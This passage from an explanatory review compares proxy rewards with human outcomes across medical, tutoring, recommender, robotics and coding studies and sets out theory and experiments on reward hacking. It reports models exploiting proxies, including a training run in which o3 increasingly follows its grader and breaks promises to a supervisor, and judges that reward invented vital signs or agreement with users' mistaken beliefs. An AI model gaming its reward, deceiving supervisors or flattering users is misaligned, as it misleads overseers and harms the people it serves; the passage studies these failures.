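Despite its negative correlations, the reward works well for picking a single policy. The policy with the highest reward has a human return between 0% and 4.6% below the best, which is better than choosing at random in all four patients. (The percentages would change if the scale of human return started elsewhere, but the order of the policies would not.) If the designers instead chose the policy with the lowest reward because the correlations are negative, for patient 2 they would choose policy 2, which has the second-worst human return.

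If the policy with the highest reward caused side effects and the clinicians switched to the one with the second-highest, the patient would get the worst of the six policies and lose between 22% and 58% of the best human return. Trying the top two policies on the patient before choosing would avoid this.

The battery term explains at most part of the worst policy's high reward. A policy that barely stimulates saves energy and leaves the patient with symptoms, but the savings are too small to account for the whole gap. For patients 1 to 3, the amplitude can vary only between 60% and 100%, so the weakest stimulation saves at most 0.08 points per step compared with the strongest, or 24 points over a ten-minute session of 300 steps. For patient 0, whose amplitude could go down to 40%, the maximum is 36 points. The worst policy beats the third-ranked policy by 43 to 62 points, depending on the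 patient. If the sessions were equally long, the rest of the gap must come from beta power. The policy that was worst for the patient kept beta power under the threshold more often than most of the better policies did.

The policy with the worst human return ranked in the top two on the reward for all four patients. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would happen about once in 81 tries, so it looks like good evidence of a real fault in the reward. However, striking patterns are easy to find after looking at the data, and the four cases may not be independent, because each patient's set of policies included the same kind of benchmark.

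The benchmark policy, which kept stimulation constant at the minimum, probably had the worst result, but Gao and colleagues do not say which row of their tables it occupies. If it is the worst policy in each set, then a device that never adjusted anything scored higher on the reward than four of the five policies trained to maximise it. The training would then not have worked very well, and we could learn little from the experiment about what happens when a policy becomes very good at earning this reward. The weakest stimulation would also have gone with lower beta power, even though stimulation normally lowers beta power. Publishing the amplitude, the time above the threshold and the session length for each of the 24 policies would settle whether the benchmark was the worst policy.

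### The tutoring study

The tutoring study was much larger, with 1,288 students over five academic years in an introductory probability and statistics course at North Carolina State University. Each student studied the textbook, took a test, worked through 12 problems with the tutoring program, and took another test.

For each problem, the program chose whether the student should work alone, work with hints, or read the full solution. It based the choice on 140 features of the student's record, such as the time spent on each problem and the number of hints requested. The program earned one point for each answer that was at least 80% correct. It earned nothing for a worse answer or for a problem whose solution it showed, so it could earn at most 12 points per student.

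The human return was the improvement between the two tests, adjusted for the starting score:

Gᴴ = (score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

The scores are fractions, so a student who goes from 50% to 70% gets 0.2/√0.5, or 0.28. The division gives extra credit to students who started with a high score and had less room to improve. Going from 80% to 90% counts as 0.22, although the raw gain is half as large. The formula is undefined for anyone with a perfect score on the first test, because it divides by zero. The later test had 20 problems instead of 14, and the six extra problems each combined several principles, so some students may have learned something and still scored lower.

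The test gain comes from scores rather than students' own reports, so it doesn't show whether they found the program helpful, dull or stressful. The stimulation study includes ratings, but Gao and colleagues do not publish the correlation between the environmental return and the ratings alone.

In the first four years, 1,148 students used various policies, and their records later served to test off-policy evaluation methods. In the fifth year, 140 students used four target policies. One chose at random, and the other three came from the same training method with different learning rates. The correlations between points and test gains were as follows.

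| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.089 | 0.154 | 0.183 |
| Spearman | 0.082 | 0.156 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.103 |

All ten correlations are positive but weak. The highest, 0.183 among the 140 students of the final year, implies that points account for only about 3% of the variation in test gains. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.34, so it is just distinguishable from zero, but the Spearman correlation for the same year is not. The differences between years are probably not worth interpreting. If the earlier students were spread evenly, there were about 287 a year, and each Pearson correlation for those years has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way.

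Gao and colleagues blame the coarse reward. A correct answer earns one point whether the student worked it out alone or followed hints, although the student may have learned more in one case than in the other. Showing a solution always earns zero, whether the student could have solved the problem or would learn best by reading the solution. Training on these points therefore favors showing a solution only if it helps the student answer later problems.

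This is plausible, but there is another likely cause, which finer grading would not remove. Points measure how much a student can do, whereas the human return measures how much the student has improved. Suppose one student earns all 12 points and goes from 95% to 97% on the tests, for a human return of 0.09, while another earns five points and goes from 40% to 70%, for a human return of 0.39. The first student's session gets a much higher reward, mainly because she knew more at the start. Such differences between students can hide a relation between points and learning. Comparing students with similar scores on the first test would show how much these differences matter, but Gao and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

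### Comparing policies and comparing people

In the brain-stimulation study, each data point is a policy, with its returns averaged over more than ten sessions, while in the tutoring study each is a single student. The two correlations are therefore not comparable, and they don't show that the reward was misleading in brain stimulation but merely uninformative in tutoring.

The correlation between averages can be far stronger than the correlation between individuals, even when both come from the same data. A student's test gain depends on the policy, but also on many other things, such as talent, sleep and luck. Averaging over many students cancels out most of these other influences and leaves the effect of the policy.

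A simple model shows how much stronger. Suppose that points and test gains are scaled so that each varies by the same amount. Let B be the variance between policies, meaning how much the policies' true averages differ, and let W be the variance among students who use the same policy. Let b and w be the matching covariances, which measure how far points and gains move together between policies and among students. With n students per policy, the correlations are approximately

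r(single students) = (b + w) / (B + W)

r(policy averages) = (b + w/n) / (B + W/n)

Only the terms for individual differences shrink as n grows. For example, if B = 1 and W = 9, nine tenths of the variation has nothing to do with the policy. The example uses n = 35, the average number of students per policy in the final year.

| Invented case | b | w | Correlation across students | Correlation across policy averages |
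|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better policies raise both points and gains, and individual differences are pure noise | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Policies that raise points lower gains, but able students do well on both | −1 | 3 | 0.20 | −0.73 |

In the upper row, the correlation across students is only 0.10, but the reward ranks policies almost perfectly once enough students have used them. In the lower row, the correlation is twice as high, but the reward ranks the policies backwards. This could happen if a program raised students' points by giving hints that did their thinking for them, while stronger students still earned more points and learned more than weaker ones. The published tutoring correlations of 0.03 to 0.18 are compatible with either case.

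Which correlation someone needs depends on the decision. Designers choosing one policy for everybody need the correlation across policies, while a teacher using points to judge whether a particular student has learned anything needs the correlation across students. Gerster and colleagues draw a similar distinction between comparing patients and following one patient. In both cases, a result for one comparison can't replace a result for the other.

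For the tutoring study, the correlation across policies would compare the average points of each of the four target policies with its average test gain. Gao and colleagues do not publish those averages. The choice of policy mattered, since several of the estimation methods they tested picked one whose test gain was 41% below the best. But four policies are too few to show whether points would have been a better guide, because even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to almost 1.

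Testing more policies would help, because an observed correlation of 0.5 is distinguishable from zero only with at least 16 policies. In the tutoring study, 16 policies with 35 students each would require 560 students, fewer than half the number who took part over the five years. In the stimulation study, testing 16 policies for 100 minutes each would take almost 27 hours with each patient.

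## Does the same gap appear in recommenders, robot control and language models?

Human judgements are easier to collect for videos, robot clips and computer code than for brain stimulation. Researchers have compared proxy rewards with people's judgements in all of these fields and found a gap in each, though its size varies widely.

### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

A recommender chooses which posts or videos a person sees next. Most rank items by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and watch time, because users produce these signals constantly. Predicted engagement corresponds to the environmental reward. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether someone would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

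Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking shows them. They recruited 806 US Twitter users through a crowd-working site in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets from the engagement ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

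Overall, users rated tweets from the engagement ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random recent one about 52% of the time, or 45% of the time when both were political. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. The ranking therefore did better on the proxy but barely improved users' own ratings overall, and it lowered them for political tweets.

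Anger may be part of the reason, since the political tweets that the ranking selected expressed 0.75 standard deviations more of it. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by people's answers, anger fell, but the tweets that disappeared were mostly from the other political side, so the answers are also an imperfect guide.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated about twenty tweets in one sitting. The study also compares two ways of filling a timeline. It doesn't measure how closely each tweet's predicted engagement correlates with the same person's rating, and that correlation could be higher.

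### Satisfaction and watch time on video platforms

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer relation between engagement and satisfaction at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Under some videos, the app asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offered the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. Viewers engaged significantly more than their own average with videos they called satisfying, and significantly less with videos they called dissatisfying. Li and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation.

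They show it in a chart of group averages, without a coefficient, and a significant difference between averages can go with a weak correlation. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by d standard deviations, the correlation is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would be easy to detect with 10,000 answers in each group, but it corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a correlation of 0.45.

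Li and colleagues provide better evidence with a seven-day experiment on live traffic in two parts of the app. They added the questionnaire answers to the ranking system's training and compared the new version with the existing one. Watch time rose by 0.56% in one part and 0.46% in the other. The measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and dissatisfied answers fell. These changes are small, but they show that a platform can improve satisfaction without giving up watch time. The experiment doesn't establish that training for more watch time would have made viewers more satisfied.

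Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mend the Measurement Gap* why watch time might not reflect how much a viewer enjoys a video. On YouTube Shorts, which they study, watch time depends heavily on video length. If a viewer happily watches all of a ten-second joke and then gives up on a three-minute recipe after 30 seconds, watch time ranks the recipe higher. Using the share of the video watched fixes this case but creates another problem. A dull eight-second clip that ends before she can swipe away scores 100%, while a three-minute talk that she enjoys for two minutes scores 67%.

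Chang and colleagues built a model with one part that predicts behaviour only from the video's length, the viewing session and the user's habits. A second part learns what those circumstances don't explain, and its output goes into the ranking. Predicted watch time rose with video length, as expected, but the model's score for how much the user wanted to watch stayed roughly flat. Neither part predicted likes well by itself. The first scored 0.19 and the second 0.07 on a measure where the full model scored 0.32. Chang and colleagues suggest that circumstances, such as how freely someone gives likes, hide much of the information a like carries about preference.

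In a 14-day experiment, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. Chang and colleagues don't define that measure, so it is unclear how much of it comes from asking viewers.

The Kuaishou and YouTube findings are compatible, because satisfied people can watch more on average even though video length also has a large effect on watch time. But length could inflate the Kuaishou correlation if longer videos also tend to be better. Comparing satisfied and dissatisfied viewers of equally long videos would show how much of the correlation remains.

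Kuaishou's answers also came from an unrepresentative set of viewers. The question appeared only after someone had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point of the video, so people who swiped away at once never saw it. It appeared on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who saw it clicked on it, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views. Statistical methods can correct for some of this selection, but not for viewers who were never asked.

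### Ratings and returns in simulated robot control

In simulated robot control, the designers can compute every return exactly, so any disagreement between the returns and people's ratings is easy to see. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots. Seven rated an arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. Each person gave 100 ratings per task and chose how many grades to use, which ranged from four to twelve.

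Participants frequently gave different ratings to clips with similar environmental returns. The paper's main text illustrates this with charts for four people and gives no correlation. Kharyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people have preferences the reward leaves out. For example, one robot may hop smoothly and another lurch forward for the same number of points. But participants might also have rated the same clip differently on a second viewing. Asking them to rate some clips twice would have separated unmeasured preferences from inconsistent rating.

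The disagreement doesn't seem to have mattered much for training. Later in the study, Kharyal and colleagues learned one set of rewards from the human ratings and another from simulated ratings calculated from the environmental returns. Policies trained on the two sets performed almost equally well. Much of the disagreement over individual clips may have averaged out.

However, performance here means environmental return. Nobody asked the participants whether they preferred the robots trained on their ratings. If the ratings contained something valuable that the environmental reward lacks, this test would not have measured it.

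### Automatic scores and human ratings of web pages

The closest relation between a reward and human ratings with a published coefficient comes from education software. *CogEvol* (CogEvol team, 2026) describes language models that write slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The reward for a web page combines AI judges' scores of screenshots with automatic checks, in which a program opens the page in a browser and operates its controls. To test this reward, the team collected human ratings of the overall quality of 128 pages, on a scale from 0 to 5. Whoever rated the pages did not see the reward. The paper refers to "the rater", so one person may have rated all the pages.

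The Spearman correlation between reward and rating was 0.749, and the Pearson correlation was 0.675. With 128 pages, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is about 0.57 to 0.76, but the real uncertainty is larger because the pages came from only eight lesson briefs. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose between versions of the judges' instructions, which tends to make the chosen version's agreement look higher than it is.

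A more serious problem is that the sample mixes a weak model with a strong one. For each brief, a small model wrote eight pages and a large model wrote another eight. Any sensible reward will be higher on average for the large model's pages, and that alone produces a correlation with the ratings. Suppose the large model's pages are better by two standard deviations on both reward and rating, but reward and rating are unrelated among pages from the same model. The correlation across all pages would still be 0.5.

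During training, the reward has to correctly rank eight pages that one model wrote for the same brief, which is harder than ranking a mixed set of pages. The published correlations pool all 128 pages, so they could be much higher than the correlation within a group of eight.

The rewards were also much higher than the human rater's scores, averaging 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 (1.25 out of 5) for the rater. A constant difference like this does not affect the ranking of pages, but it matters to anyone using the reward to decide whether a page is good enough for students.

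The difference went the other way for 18 pages that didn't respond to clicks. The reward gave them all zero, while the rater gave 13 of them some credit. The team had added the rule that such pages score zero after an earlier reward produced games that looked good in screenshots but didn't work. By the team's own figures, the disagreement on these pages was no larger than the general one, although the team describes it as larger. The rater also put these pages near the bottom, with an average of 0.32 out of 5, or 0.06 on the common scale.

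### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Developers of coding models often use automated tests as a reward, because a computer can run them after every attempt. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares such tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. They did not know whether a human or an AI had written each patch. The study improves on an earlier one in which METR's own staff reviewed patches for 18 tasks.

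Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their past decisions, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divides the AI models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The five models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Other patches broke something else or failed to solve the problem, which were real errors that the tests had missed.

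The models may have been capable of acceptable work despite these figures. They had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for one problem out of 27. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. On this evidence, the tests are fairly reliable when they reject a patch, but not when they accept one.

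The test results also didn't reflect a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker.

### When training makes a model follow its grader

Unlike these comparisons, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) follows a single model through training. It compares four stages of a training run for OpenAI's language model o3, all before any safety training, to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's answers.

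Watching the model work can't answer this question as long as the grader and the users want the same thing. So the researchers created a conflict. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded one coding style and users preferred another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. If R is how often a copy uses a given style, the grader's influence is

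Δ = logit R(grader favours the style) − logit R(grader favours the alternative)

where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]. A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader. The logit avoids a problem with plain percentages, which have little room to change when they are already near 0 or 100.

On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of these other parties.

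In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set had the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
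|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

(The last column is a new calculation from the published percentages.)

The late model was more honest than the early one when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, so anyone who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model. Any measured agreement between a reward and human judgement can mislead in the same way, because a model that follows its grader will look good wherever the grader is right.

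Højmark and colleagues show how the gap could widen during training even if the reward stays the same. Their study doesn't measure how satisfied people were with o3 at any stage, because the preferences came from invented documents, no users were asked to judge the results, and the model was not the version that OpenAI released.

### Why the relation is stronger in some cases

| Case | What the study compares | Who judged | Relation between proxy and judgement |
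|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Two ranking policies | 806 paid participants, rating tweets from both | Almost none overall, negative for politics |
| Kuaishou videos | Single videos | Viewers who kept watching and chose to answer | Positive, size unknown |
| Kuaishou experiment | Two ranking policies | The same kind of viewers | Both rose by less than 1% |
| Robot clips | Single clips | Six or seven people per task | Many disagreements, size unknown |
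| Lesson pages | Single pages from two models | Apparently one rater | Spearman 0.75, Pearson 0.68 |
| Code patches | Single patches | Four maintainers | About half of the passing patches acceptable |

The reward for lesson pages probably does best because it measures nearly the same thing as what the rater judges. Both cover the look of a page, its content and whether its controls work. Engagement on Twitter is further from what Milli and colleagues asked about, since people also reply to tweets that annoy them. Tests fall in between because they check whether code works in certain cases, which maintainers care about, but not whether it is easy to read and maintain.

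The wording of the question may explain part of the contrast between Twitter and Kuaishou. Satisfaction with the current video is an immediate reaction, much like continuing to watch it. Wanting more tweets of the same kind is a judgement about the future, and people can be gripped by tweets they would rather see less of.

The measured correlation between engagement and satisfaction also depends on who answers. Twitter participants rated tweets they would normally have scrolled past, while Kuaishou asked only people who had already shown some interest. Leaving out people who swipe away quickly could make the correlation look weaker, because it removes many videos with both low engagement and low satisfaction. Relying on volunteers could make it look stronger, if people with strong feelings are more likely to answer.

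Most of these studies compare single items. As the tutoring example showed, that doesn't establish how the proxy ranks whole policies. The studies that do compare policies had different results. On Twitter, the policy built to maximise engagement gave people barely more of what they said they wanted. At Kuaishou, a policy trained partly on people's answers also improved engagement. Perhaps satisfying people usually keeps them watching, but many things can also hold their attention without satisfying them. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different platforms and questions.

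The studies also collected judgements during the experience or soon after the person had seen the item, whereas the tutoring study took the human return from a test after all the exercises. A viewer who is satisfied with each video may still regret the whole evening, and a question under a single video can't measure that regret.

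## Can a reward that correlates with human outcomes still fail when it is optimised?

A reward that correlates with human outcomes can still fail when it is optimised, because the correlation describes recorded behaviour and optimisation changes that behaviour. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour too rare in the records to have affected the correlation much.

Some invented figures for the tutoring program show how this works. Suppose its current policy produces three kinds of course.

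| What happens | Share of courses now | Points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student struggles | 49% | 8 | 4 |
| The student does well | 49% | 14 | 8 |
| Hints give away every answer | 2% | 20 | 1 |

Across these courses, points and ratings correlate at 0.74, more strongly than in most of the studies above. But the policy that earns the most points gives every student every answer. Under that policy, average points rise from 11.2 to 20, and the average rating falls from 5.9 to 1.

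A more modest policy might help the struggling students do well and leave the other courses as they are. Points would rise to 14.1 and ratings to 7.9. Both policies increase the same reward, so the designers can't tell from the correlation alone which one they will get.

### When a proxy counts as hacked

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this problem in *Correlated Proxies*. Under their definition, a proxy reward must have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy represents the behaviour the designers had in mind, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

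Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Comparing results with the base policy separates hacking from mediocre results. Skalse and colleagues (2022) used a much stricter earlier definition, under which a proxy was "unhackable" only if it was essentially a rescaled copy of the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues' main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. When everyone drives normally, commutes are shorter when the average speed is higher. But a self-driving car can raise the average speed by stopping on the highway on-ramp. The cars behind it can't merge, so highway traffic flows freely, but the blocked cars never arrive.

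Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy it is compared with. A ventilator policy that is worse than current care might still beat one that picks settings at random, and so would not count as hacking if the random policy were the base.

### What a correlation guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a policy's gain in true reward, given its proxy gain and the correlation. Their theorem uses the rewards of single steps, but nobody observes the immediate human reward of a step. To apply the theorem to human outcomes, we can treat a whole episode as one decision, with one environmental return and one human return. The occupancy measure is then the proportion of episodes of each kind.

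The proof starts by putting both rewards on a common scale. From each reward, subtract its average under the base policy, then divide by its standard deviation under the base policy. Call the results X for the proxy and Y for the true reward. It is always possible to write

X = rY + √(1 − r²) · U

where U is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. Under the base policy, U has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with Y. Averaging both sides over the new policy's episodes and rearranging gives

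true gain = (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · average of U]

The designers can't observe the average of U, but they can limit it by measuring how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The measure is the chi-squared divergence, summed over all kinds of episode:

χ² = Σ (new share − old share)² / old share

Since U averages 0 under the base policy, its average under the new policy is Σ (new share − old share) · U. Each term is the product of √(old share) · U and (new share − old share)/√(old share). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the first factors' summed squares times the same quantity for the second factors. Here those are 1 and √χ². The average of U is therefore at most √χ², and

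true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

For the modest tutoring policy, χ² is 0.98, so the theorem guarantees improvement if the proxy gain exceeds 0.67 standard deviations. The gain is 0.91, which guarantees that ratings rise by at least 0.7 points, and they actually rise by 2.0. For the policy that gives away every answer, χ² is 49, and the proxy gain would have to exceed 4.7 standard deviations. It is 2.7, so the theorem does not guarantee improvement.

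Because χ² divides by the old share, it becomes large when the new policy often does things the base policy rarely did. If the new policy does something the base policy never did, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee.

The same inequality shows that neither the proxy gain nor the true gain can exceed √χ², so the next table gives everything as a multiple of √χ².

| Correlation r | Proxy gain needed | Largest possible proxy gain | Largest true gain the theorem can guarantee |
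|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.183 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.09 |

The last row uses the correlation between points and test gains in the final year of the tutoring study, which is 0.183. At that level the guarantee is of little use. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a new policy produced only the higher-scoring half of the old episodes. Its proxy gain would be 0.80 times √χ². That is enough at a correlation of 0.9, but at 0.183 the gain must reach 0.98 times √χ². To achieve this, the policy would have to make each episode more or less common almost exactly in line with its score. A tutoring program can't do that, because scores depend partly on the student's ability and the program doesn't choose its students.

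A cleverer proof would not help. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst result that any true reward with the given correlation could produce:

true gain ≥ r · proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This raises the guaranteed improvement for the modest tutoring policy from 0.7 to 0.9 rating points. But the new bound becomes positive at the same proxy gain as the old one, so the thresholds of 0.44 and 0.98 are the best possible from the correlation alone.

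Without a guarantee, the policy may still be harmless. If U is luck that no policy can influence, its average stays at zero, and any gain in the proxy comes with a gain in the true outcome, however weak the correlation. A guarantee must also hold when the policy can exploit U. To tell the two cases apart, designers need to know why the proxy and the outcome disagree.

### Four experiments with a penalty for moving away

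The theorem suggests a training method. Instead of maximising the proxy return alone, the designers maximise

proxy return − λ√χ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on four tasks. One was the traffic simulator. In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The true reward there measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy puts the price of insulin first. On the fourth task, a language model answers questions, and a small reward model (a program trained to predict which answers people prefer) serves as the proxy for a larger one.

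The table shows the true reward in each case, as the median of five training runs. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
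| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising each one without a penalty made the true reward much worse. All four policies optimised with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy.

The usual penalty, which is common in training language models, compares the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. In the insulin task, a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step and hardly differ from the base policy by that measure. Over time, though, the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty also covers the situations a policy reaches, so it counts that drift. (For the language model, each answer is a single decision, so there is no such drift, and the two penalties differ only in their formula.)

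The results are less useful as a practical guide than they look, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each method by checking the true reward, which designers usually can't do. Performance depends heavily on this choice. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best strength gave −54, nearly as bad as no penalty. In the insulin task, the strongest χ² penalty gave −113, worse than the base policy. By the theorem, a penalty that strong should rule out hacking, so the poor result probably comes from the training, which only approximates the penalty and the best policy.

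The experiments also involved no human judgements. In the language-model task, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

Liu and colleagues use their worst-case formula for training. At each stage, they calculate which true reward with the assumed correlation to the proxy would be worst for the current policy, then train the policy to do better under that reward. On versions of the same tasks, this gave better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising because the method maximises them. Designers have to assume a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task.

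A variant of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. Designers can then use the worst-case weights to see where the proxy is weak. In the traffic task, most of the weight went to acceleration. But the variant did less well when its list left out features of the true reward, as such lists usually do for human outcomes.

### Agreement falls during training

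The correlation between a proxy reward and human outcomes depends on the policy's behaviour, so it can change as the policy learns. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tracked this correlation in two language models, one that wrote short stories and one that wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Each proxy reward came from a copy of the model being trained, which graded the work, and a stronger language model stood in for a human expert.

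They measured agreement by comparing answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is how much better it scores than the average answer to that prompt, and the measure is the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's. There is a good reason to expect this correlation to matter. If a small training step of size η makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its proxy advantage, then

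change in expert score ≈ η · average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

So a positive correlation implies that the next small step will help. It doesn't imply that the thousandth step will.

The correlation fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. With the original proxies, the expert's scores rose at first, then declined within a few hundred steps. Compared with training directly on the expert's scores, stopping before the decline captured only 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans. In some later rounds, the expert's scores fell even while the measured correlation was positive.

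Part of the fall in correlation may be harmless. After long training, nearly all the stories scored close to the proxy's maximum, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation. The falling expert scores are stronger evidence of a real problem. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they used a model in place of a human expert, who might be less consistent.

Designers can ask the expert for new judgements during training. They can also choose better examples before training starts, as Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) propose in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Designers commonly correct an automatic judge by having experts label a sample of the model's normal output, but this sample will probably miss the judge's worst mistakes if they concern rare outputs.

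Training can make those rare outputs common. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where β sets how strongly the training optimises. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 3% of the time and the judge scores that answer 0.6 points above the right one. With β = 4, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by about 11, which raises its frequency to about 25%.

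Envelope sampling selects outputs for labelling that training could make common. For each output, it calculates the highest probability the output could reach if the true reward differed from the judge's score by up to a set limit. It then samples outputs in proportion to these probabilities. The limit is the method's weak point, because designers usually can't check how far the judge's scores are from the true reward.

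Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it also rewarded notes with invented vital signs. They corrected the judge's instructions using eight labelled notes, chosen either from normal output or by envelope sampling, and then trained the model.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
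|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, judge corrected with normal notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, judge corrected with envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented most of the damage, but quality barely rose above its starting level. Another language model rated the quality and flagged the invented findings, so it is unclear whether physicians would agree with its judgments.

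In a second test, the judge favoured answers that agreed with a user's mistaken belief. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on normal answers still left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 envelope samples instead lowered it to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of training by formula, so real training may go less smoothly.

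These results suggest that a more capable optimiser can do more damage with the same proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this holds generally for rewards based only on outcomes. They compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to reach an arbitrary goal. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's abilities by the right amount gives valuable results. They assume that the system finds the best possible policy for a fixed proxy, and the trained policies in the experiments above are far from optimal in that sense.

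### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers encountered this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a surrogate measure, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

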